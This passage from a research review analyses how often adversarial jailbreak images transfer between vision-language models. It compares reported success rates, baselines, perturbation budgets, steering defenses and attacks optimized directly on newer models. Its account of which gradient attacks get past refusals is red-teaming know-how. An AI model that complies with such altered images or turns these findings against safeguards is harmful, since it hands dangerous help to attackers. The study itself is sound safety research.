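Shared components do not predict these rates either. LLaVA-1.6 has the same kind of encoder and connector as the attacked model, LLaVA-1.5, while InstructBLIP has a related Vicuna backbone. InstructBLIP had the highest rate on MaliciousInstruct and the lowest on the other two collections. Creating the image on InstructBLIP instead of LLaVA-1.5 also made little difference to Idefics3, whose two rates on MaliciousInstruct were 50 and 53 percent. The requests and the tested model seem to matter more than the model used to create the image.

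Repeated attempts can produce a high success rate even if the altered images do nothing. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 5 percent of the time with any image, and its answers vary randomly. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

The results suggest that requests differ widely in how likely they are to succeed. If each request to LLaVA-1.6 had a 26 percent chance of succeeding with any one image, almost all would succeed within 100 attempts, but only 61 percent did. Those that succeeded took about ten attempts on average, assuming that Lin and colleagues counted each failed request as 100 attempts in their reported average, as they appear to have done. The model may readily answer some requests whatever the image, or some of its refusals may be easier to break than others.

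At least one of these models, InstructBLIP, probably gives harmful answers often even without an attack. MiniGPT-4, which shares most of InstructBLIP's design, gave harmful answers to between 20 and 50 percent of Qi and colleagues' requests, depending on the category, when shown an ordinary picture. The attack may therefore account for only a modest part of InstructBLIP's 53 percent rate with a single altered image.

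Another of Lin and colleagues' tests suggests the same problem. They took images from a modified attack and added random noise of up to 32/255, which was also the attack's own limit. The attack succeeded on Idefics3 62 to 68 percent of the time with noise and 64 percent without it. The modified images may tolerate noise well, as they were designed to, but noise would also have little effect if Idefics3 would have answered many of the requests anyway. Testing the same requests with ordinary images would distinguish between these explanations.

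### How far the results conflict

| Study | What counted as success | Images per request | No-attack rate given? | Reported transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | High rating for harmful, useful help | One | Yes | Only between close relatives |
| Qi and colleagues | Toxic text | One, best of four reported | Yes | Rises of 8.7 to 23.3 points |
| Niu and colleagues | Any relevant answer | Two in the highest figures | No | 28–59% |
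| Lin and colleagues | No refusal phrase, and harmful according to a classifier | Up to 100 | No | 25.6–84% for the ordinary attack on the three models above |

The studies conflict much less than their reported rates suggest. The two studies with baselines have compatible results. Images transferred well between two closely related released models and between closely related Prismatic models, but rarely between other models. The two studies with high compliance rates don't establish how much of the compliance the images caused.

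The judges may explain some of the remaining difference. Lin and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues tried but rejected because it often disagreed with their own reading of the answers. A mildly harmful answer can also pass Lin and colleagues' test but would get only a middling score from Claude.

Some of the extra transfer could still be real. Lin and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, while Schaeffer and colleagues did not, and an attack with less freedom may have to rely on weaknesses that more models share. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that too much freedom may have made their images specific to one model. But the attack by Lin and colleagues did not work well on every model. Even with 100 attempts, it succeeded on only 1 percent of the MaliciousInstruct requests to Llama 3.2 Vision and 5 percent of those to Qwen2.5-VL.

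### Why a jailbreak image can fit only one model

To explain poor transfer, Lin and colleagues examined how easily a finished jailbreak image stops working on LLaVA-1.5, the model it was made for. They found that these images lie in sharp regions of the loss, where a small change to the image or the model's weights makes the loss rise steeply. Changing the pixel values by 0.03, about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, was enough to undo an attack when the change followed the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Changing the weights by only 0.0002 could also undo an attack.

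This fits the decline in transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues saw as a model continued to train. The pixel test is less informative than it looks because it used the most damaging direction, and random noise of the same size might do much less. The weight test is closer to transfer, though two separately trained models differ by far more than a slight change to the weights.

To find where in the network this fragility arises, Lin and colleagues mixed the internal features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary one:

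mixed features = (1 − μ) × jailbreak features + μ × ordinary features

At layer 31, the attack still worked when ordinary features made up 40 percent of the mixture, but at layer 11 it failed unless more than 90 percent came from the jailbreak image. Mixtures of two different jailbreak images also worked in later layers but failed in earlier ones. In InstructBLIP, too, the attack withstood less mixing towards the early layers. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attacks depend on early-layer features that are specific to one model.

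This agrees with the Prismatic evidence that transfer depends on the learned connection between image and language, because the early layers of a backbone work most directly on the connector's output. Part of the contrast between layers may arise simply because a change at layer 11 has many more layers in which to grow than a change at layer 31.

Lin and colleagues found that jailbreak images are also fragile because they come to depend on fine detail. They divided each altered image into bands of spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine patterns, and removed one band at a time. Early in optimization, the attack depended mostly on broad shapes. Fine patterns became more important as optimization continued, until removing a single high-frequency band could make the attack fail. Models that have learned similar things about objects may still react differently to such patterns. This fits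 the earlier finding that resizing and compression, which smooth away fine detail, disabled most jailbreak images for Qwen-VL.

Models may still share weaknesses. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* searches for image features that stay effective across models, and *Simulated Ensemble Attack* demonstrates a weakness that ordinary attacks miss. Ordinary jailbreak images made for Qwen2-VL rarely worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model, but a modified attack succeeded more than 86.5 percent of the time. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the answer begins with the words the attacker intended, because fine-tuning alone can make a model stop refusing. The modified attack also uses text to steer the model towards those words, so the image may not account for all of its success.

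## Tests of newer models, 2024 to 2026

Most of the models tested above date from 2023 or early 2024. Several later models refuse harmful requests much more reliably, and jailbreak images made on LLaVA-1.5 almost never work on some of them. But when researchers optimized images directly on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, these models gave harmful answers about 70 percent of the time, roughly as often as older models do.

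### Images made on older models

In the transfer tests by Lin and colleagues, images made on LLaVA-1.5 worked far less often on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL than on the other open models. They also tested the images on three commercial models, using 100 requests from each collection. The table gives success rates for their ordinary gradient attack, with up to 100 images per request.

| Tested model | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | HADES |
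|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 1% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 5% | 1.5% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The lowest rate on any of the other three open models was 25.6 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. They class Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL as early-fusion models, which handle images and text with a single tokenizer, and the other three as adapter-based. But neither model fits the early-fusion description, because both have a separate vision encoder, connected to the language model through cross-attention adapters in Llama 3.2 Vision and an MLP projector in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL's connector is also more similar to LLaVA-1.5's than InstructBLIP's Q-Former is, yet the images worked much better on InstructBLIP.

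A low transfer rate could have several causes. The tested model may differ too much from the source model for the image to work, it may reliably refuse harmful requests whatever the image, or it may actually resist altered images.

Reliable refusals probably explain part of the difference. On MaliciousInstruct, only one of the 100 requests succeeded on Llama 3.2 Vision, and the average number of attempts was 99.01. If each failed request counts as 100 attempts, the one success came on the first image, and all 9,900 attempts on the other requests failed. The model would probably have answered that one request whatever image came with it. If a model instead gave a harmful answer at random 1 percent of the time, about 63 percent of requests would succeed within 100 attempts.

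Lin and colleagues give no rate for ordinary images, but this matters less here than for the older models. The rate under attack is so low that the rate for ordinary images can hardly be much higher.

Qwen2.5-VL's 25.3 percent on HADES is harder to interpret because HADES pairs each request with a related harmful picture, whose content may account for many of the successes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model gave harmful answers to 36.3 percent of requests in MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that uses harmful pictures and written words but no gradient optimization.

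Lin and colleagues' text attack, developed on Mistral, succeeded on 74 percent of MaliciousInstruct requests to the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, but on only 13 percent of those to Llama 3.2 Vision and 5 percent of those to Qwen2.5-VL. The two newer models also resisted transferred text fairly well, which suggests that their resistance isn't specific to images. But their backbones differ from Mistral, so the low success rates could reflect strong refusals, poor transfer from Mistral to a different backbone, or both.

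Changing the source model could help measure the effect of distance. When Lin and colleagues made the images on InstructBLIP, the rates on MaliciousInstruct were again 1 percent for Llama 3.2 Vision and 5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. But InstructBLIP is also a 2023 model with a Vicuna backbone, so it may be just as far from the newer models as LLaVA-1.5. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a newer source, Qwen2-VL-7B. The best attack in its comparison had average success rates of 52 to 71 percent on other models, depending on the test. A closer source may have contributed to these higher rates, but so may the attack, and an average over several models doesn't show how well the newest ones resisted the attacks.

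### Images optimized on the newer models

Most of the direct attacks on newer models appear in papers about defenses, which also report how often an attack succeeds on the unprotected model. Many of these defenses use activation steering, which shifts the backbone's internal states towards those associated with refusal while the model generates an answer, and leaves its weights unchanged.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, by Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of MiniGPT-4), compared three models on 110 harmful requests. The requests came from AdvBench and a dataset published by Anthropic, the same two sources that Fu and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the undefended models under PGD, the many-step gradient attack.

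| Study | Model | Ordinary image | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | MiniGPT-4, 13B (2023) | 25 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 54 |
| | LLaVA-1.5, 13B (2023) | 14 | 52 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| | Qwen2-VL, 7B (2024) | 0 | 67 | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision, 8B (2024) | Not reported | 63 | 64 | 65 | 67 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B (2025) | Not reported | 70 | 71 | 73 | 75 |

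Qwen2-VL was the most susceptible of the three models in this test. With an ordinary image, it gave no harmful answers, while the older LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 both gave some. Under attack, it gave more harmful answers than either of them at every budget. The attack at 16/255 turned 67 percent of its previously safe answers harmful, compared with a net 44 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and 27 percent for MiniGPT-4.

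Zhu and colleagues also tried other gradient attacks, and the order of the models changed with the attack, so the results don't show that newer models are generally easier to jailbreak. Auto-PGD at 32/255 succeeded 90 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 78 percent on Qwen2-VL and 76 percent on MiniGPT-4. An attack that carries momentum from one step to the next succeeded 89 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 78 percent on Qwen2-VL and 79 percent on MiniGPT-4. All three models are highly vulnerable.

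Qwen2-VL's greater ability may also have raised PGD's success rate against it. As in Geng and colleagues' tests, a weak model can appear resistant because its confused answers don't count as harmful. Qwen2-VL scored 49 on MM-Vet, the general test of image understanding, against 33 for LLaVA-1.5 and 19 for MiniGPT-4. The models rank in the same order by attack success rate at 16/255, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

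Even without an attack, Qwen2-VL's safety tuning evidently protects against direct harmful requests much better than against toxic continuations. The model refused every harmful request when it received an ordinary image, but its toxicity score on provocative passages from RealToxicityPrompts was 38.5 percent, higher than MiniGPT-4's 30.7 percent. An image altered at 16/255 raised the scores to 50.5 percent for Qwen2-VL and 39.7 percent for MiniGPT-4.

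The two studies in the table are not fully independent, because both take their attack procedure from *Steering Away from Harm* (2024), which presents an earlier steering defense called ASTRA. Neither study tested a perturbation budget below 16/255, so the results don't show whether newer models resist smaller image changes better than older ones.

### The same model under transfer and direct attack

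Qwen2.5-VL is the most useful case for explaining low transfer rates, because researchers have attacked it both with images made on another model and with images made on Qwen2.5-VL itself. On AdvBench, Lin and colleagues used up to 100 images made on LLaVA-1.5 and got harmful answers to only 1.5 percent of requests. Fu and colleagues optimized images directly on Qwen2.5-VL and succeeded 71 percent of the time with the same perturbation budget, 32/255. Both groups used a HarmBench classifier to judge the answers, although Lin and colleagues also checked for refusal phrases.

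Only about half of Fu and colleagues' requests came from AdvBench, and they do not report a no-attack rate. Still, the AdvBench result from the transfer test puts a rough limit on how much of the 71 percent could have occurred without an attack. Suppose the model would answer 1.5 percent of the AdvBench requests and, in the worst case, every one of the Anthropic requests. If the test used the two sources in the proportions that Fu and colleagues describe, the no-attack rate would be:

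(416 × 0.015 + 415 × 1) / 831 ≈ 51 percent

Even then, the altered image would have added about 20 percentage points. The true effect is probably much larger, because a model that refuses nearly all AdvBench requests is unlikely to accept every request in the other collection.

The low transfer rate on Qwen2.5-VL therefore can't be due to a general resistance to altered images. Images optimized on LLaVA-1.5 fail mainly because they aren't tailored to Qwen2.5-VL, which also refuses so reliably that few requests succeed by chance. The explanation for Llama 3.2 Vision remains open because none of these studies optimized a jailbreak image on it. It lost comparatively little accuracy in a degradation test, but that test measured wrong answers rather than compliance with harmful requests.

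The result for Qwen2.5-VL also holds with other gradient methods. With the momentum attack, Fu and colleagues succeeded 77 percent of the time at 16/255 and 87 percent with no limit. Auto-PGD reached 61 percent at 16/255, below plain PGD, although researchers usually consider Auto-PGD stronger. When attacks give different rates at the same budget, the highest is the best available measure of vulnerability, because the other attacks failed to find images that work.

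### Attacks with different aims

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) report results for Qwen2.5-VL that look far more reassuring. They used 40 requests about illegal activities and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The attacks included Qi and colleagues' toxic-sentence image and UMK, which optimizes an image and a text string together. The table gives the number of harmful answers from the undefended models.

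| Model | Blank image | Toxic-sentence image | Image and text optimized together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 18 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B, with Llama 2 | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The toxic-sentence image had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-VL, but Fu and colleagues' attack aimed at compliance succeeded about 70 percent of the time. This matches the earlier experiments, in which safety tuning stopped the toxic-sentence attack more readily than a compliance attack. If the toxic-sentence image was made on another model, poor transfer could also have contributed to its low success rate. Someone who tested the model only with that image would probably wrongly conclude that it was robust.

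UMK succeeded on every request, but it optimized the text as well as the image, so its success rate can't show how much the image contributed. Zhu and colleagues found that optimized text alone jailbroke Qwen2-VL on 82 percent of requests, about as often as images did.

Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 had almost identical results, although MiniGPT-4 dates from 2023 and its Llama 2 backbone is nearly as old. LLaVA-1.5, which has a Vicuna backbone, behaved very differently from both. This suggests that the backbone's safety tuning predicts a model's ordinary refusals better than the model's release date does. The test's 40 requests are too few to detect small differences, but the gap between 0 and 18 is far too large to be chance.

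Attack contests support the view that newer models remain easy to jailbreak. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 ATLAS contest. In the contest's direct-attack phase, the winning team's combinations of images and text succeeded an average of about 97 percent of the time on Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

### What steering reveals about the backbone

The steering experiments also provide some evidence about where the weakness lies. Zhu and colleagues' defense, NullSteer, leaves the encoder and connector alone and changes the internal states at one layer of the backbone. It learns a correction that should leave harmless inputs unaffected. If h is an internal state, the corrected state is:

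h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes the directions that ordinary inputs use, Δ moves what remains towards refusal, and λ sets the strength. On Qwen2-VL, this reduced the attack success rate at a perturbation limit of 32/255 from 70 to 5 percent. The visual tokens were unchanged, so the backbone must still have been able to refuse despite the altered image.

Those images were not optimized against the defense. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who accounted for it on MiniGPT-4. At 64/255, this attacker succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for an attacker who ignored the defense and 49 percent against the undefended model. Changing the backbone's processing therefore helped even when the attacker accounted for the change, but the test covered only one attack and an older model.

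Fu and colleagues' defense, CARE, also acts on the backbone's internal states, but it corrects the states associated with images and text separately. On Qwen2.5-VL under the toxicity attack at 64/255, the full defense cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 5 percent. The rate was 46 percent without the visual correction and 16 percent without the text correction. Under the compliance attack, removing either correction had a similar effect, with success rates of 30 and 27 percent. This fits the idea that a compliance attack depends on how the backbone combines the image with the harmful request.

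They also blocked groups of layers to see where refusals arise. In Qwen2.5-VL, harmful answers increased most when they blocked layers 12 to 14. These are among the layers, 6 to 14, that Lee and colleagues protected when they trained Llama 2 Chat on images. The two backbones differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but refusals in both seem to depend heavily on the earlier and middle layers.

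### Qwen3-VL and other models from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tests four sizes of Qwen3-VL, along with Kimi-VL and two commercial models. Its attack combines altered images with demonstrations, which are examples placed in the conversation before the request. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
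|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 54.5 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 52.6 | 63.9 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 49.1 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 43.9 | 51.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 44.8 | 51.3 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 44.5 | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 58.1 |

Every model did worse as the perturbation budget grew, so the altered images mattered. But the demonstrations may account for much of the rate at 8/255, so the figures can't show whether Qwen3-VL resists an altered image better than Qwen2.5-VL does without the demonstrations.

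Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were harder to jailbreak at every budget. The gap between the smallest and largest was 15.7 points at 16/255 but only 7.2 points at 64/255, which again shows that a large budget can hide differences between models. Geng and colleagues had found that larger models were easier to jailbreak with an attack that relied on the model understanding a hidden instruction. Unlike the others, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model is a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion parameters for each token, so its lower rates could come from its design or training as well as its total size.

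The results for commercial models also suggest that a low transfer rate is not a fixed property of a model. The combined attack succeeded 40 to 58 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, even though attackers cannot compute gradients through either model. Lin and colleagues' images had succeeded on at most 3 percent of requests to GPT-5 and 19 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with a modified attack designed to transfer better. The model versions, requests and attacks all differ, but it seems unlikely that the newer versions became so much worse at refusing.

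Some recent papers use "white-box" more loosely. *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of attacks on vision-language models, applies it to transfer tests on models used to generate the attacks. These models include Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6. On Qwen3.6-27B, average success rates were 39.8 percent in one set of tests and 18.8 percent in another. These rates are not comparable with those from the direct attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, because the attacker may not have optimized each image on the model being tested.

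### Misleading recent models about an image

Altered images can still mislead the newest models about what a picture shows. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed photographs so that vision encoders would give them features similar to those of a chosen target photograph. They made the changes using only public encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and then tested the images on complete vision-language models. In the main tests, they changed each pixel's colour values by at most 16/255 of the full range.

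Each tested model captioned the altered photograph and the target photograph. Another language model scored how similar the two captions were in meaning, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The researchers also trained a network, SPARK, to produce a good initial change to the photograph, so that the optimization didn't have to start from random noise. The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs of photographs.

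| Tested model | Three encoders, random start | Five encoders, SPARK start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.9% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.4% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 43.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 72.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 50.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 36.8% |

These rates are high for models whose weights the attack never used, but they depended on the perturbation budget. With three encoders and a random start, the average rate over six open models fell from 61.6 percent at a budget of 16/255 to 22.5 percent at 8/255. One of the five encoders came from InternVL3, so InternVL3.5 may have been an easier target than its release date suggests.

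The experiment shows that recent models still share sensitive directions with older public encoders, so a newer encoder doesn't by itself explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer. Claude Opus 5.5 often gave the caption the attacker wanted, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to at most 3 percent of requests in Lin and colleagues' ordinary transfer test. These are different versions of Claude, but the contrast fits the idea that changing a caption is much easier than overcoming a refusal.

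The attack by Shahgir and colleagues is not a jailbreak, because the models received no harmful request. It optimizes an image to match the encoder features of a target photograph without involving the language backbone, so it doesn't search for an image that weakens refusals. Even a perfect match would only make the model respond to the altered image as it does to the target photograph. A model that refuses a harmful request accompanied by that photograph would also refuse it with the altered image.
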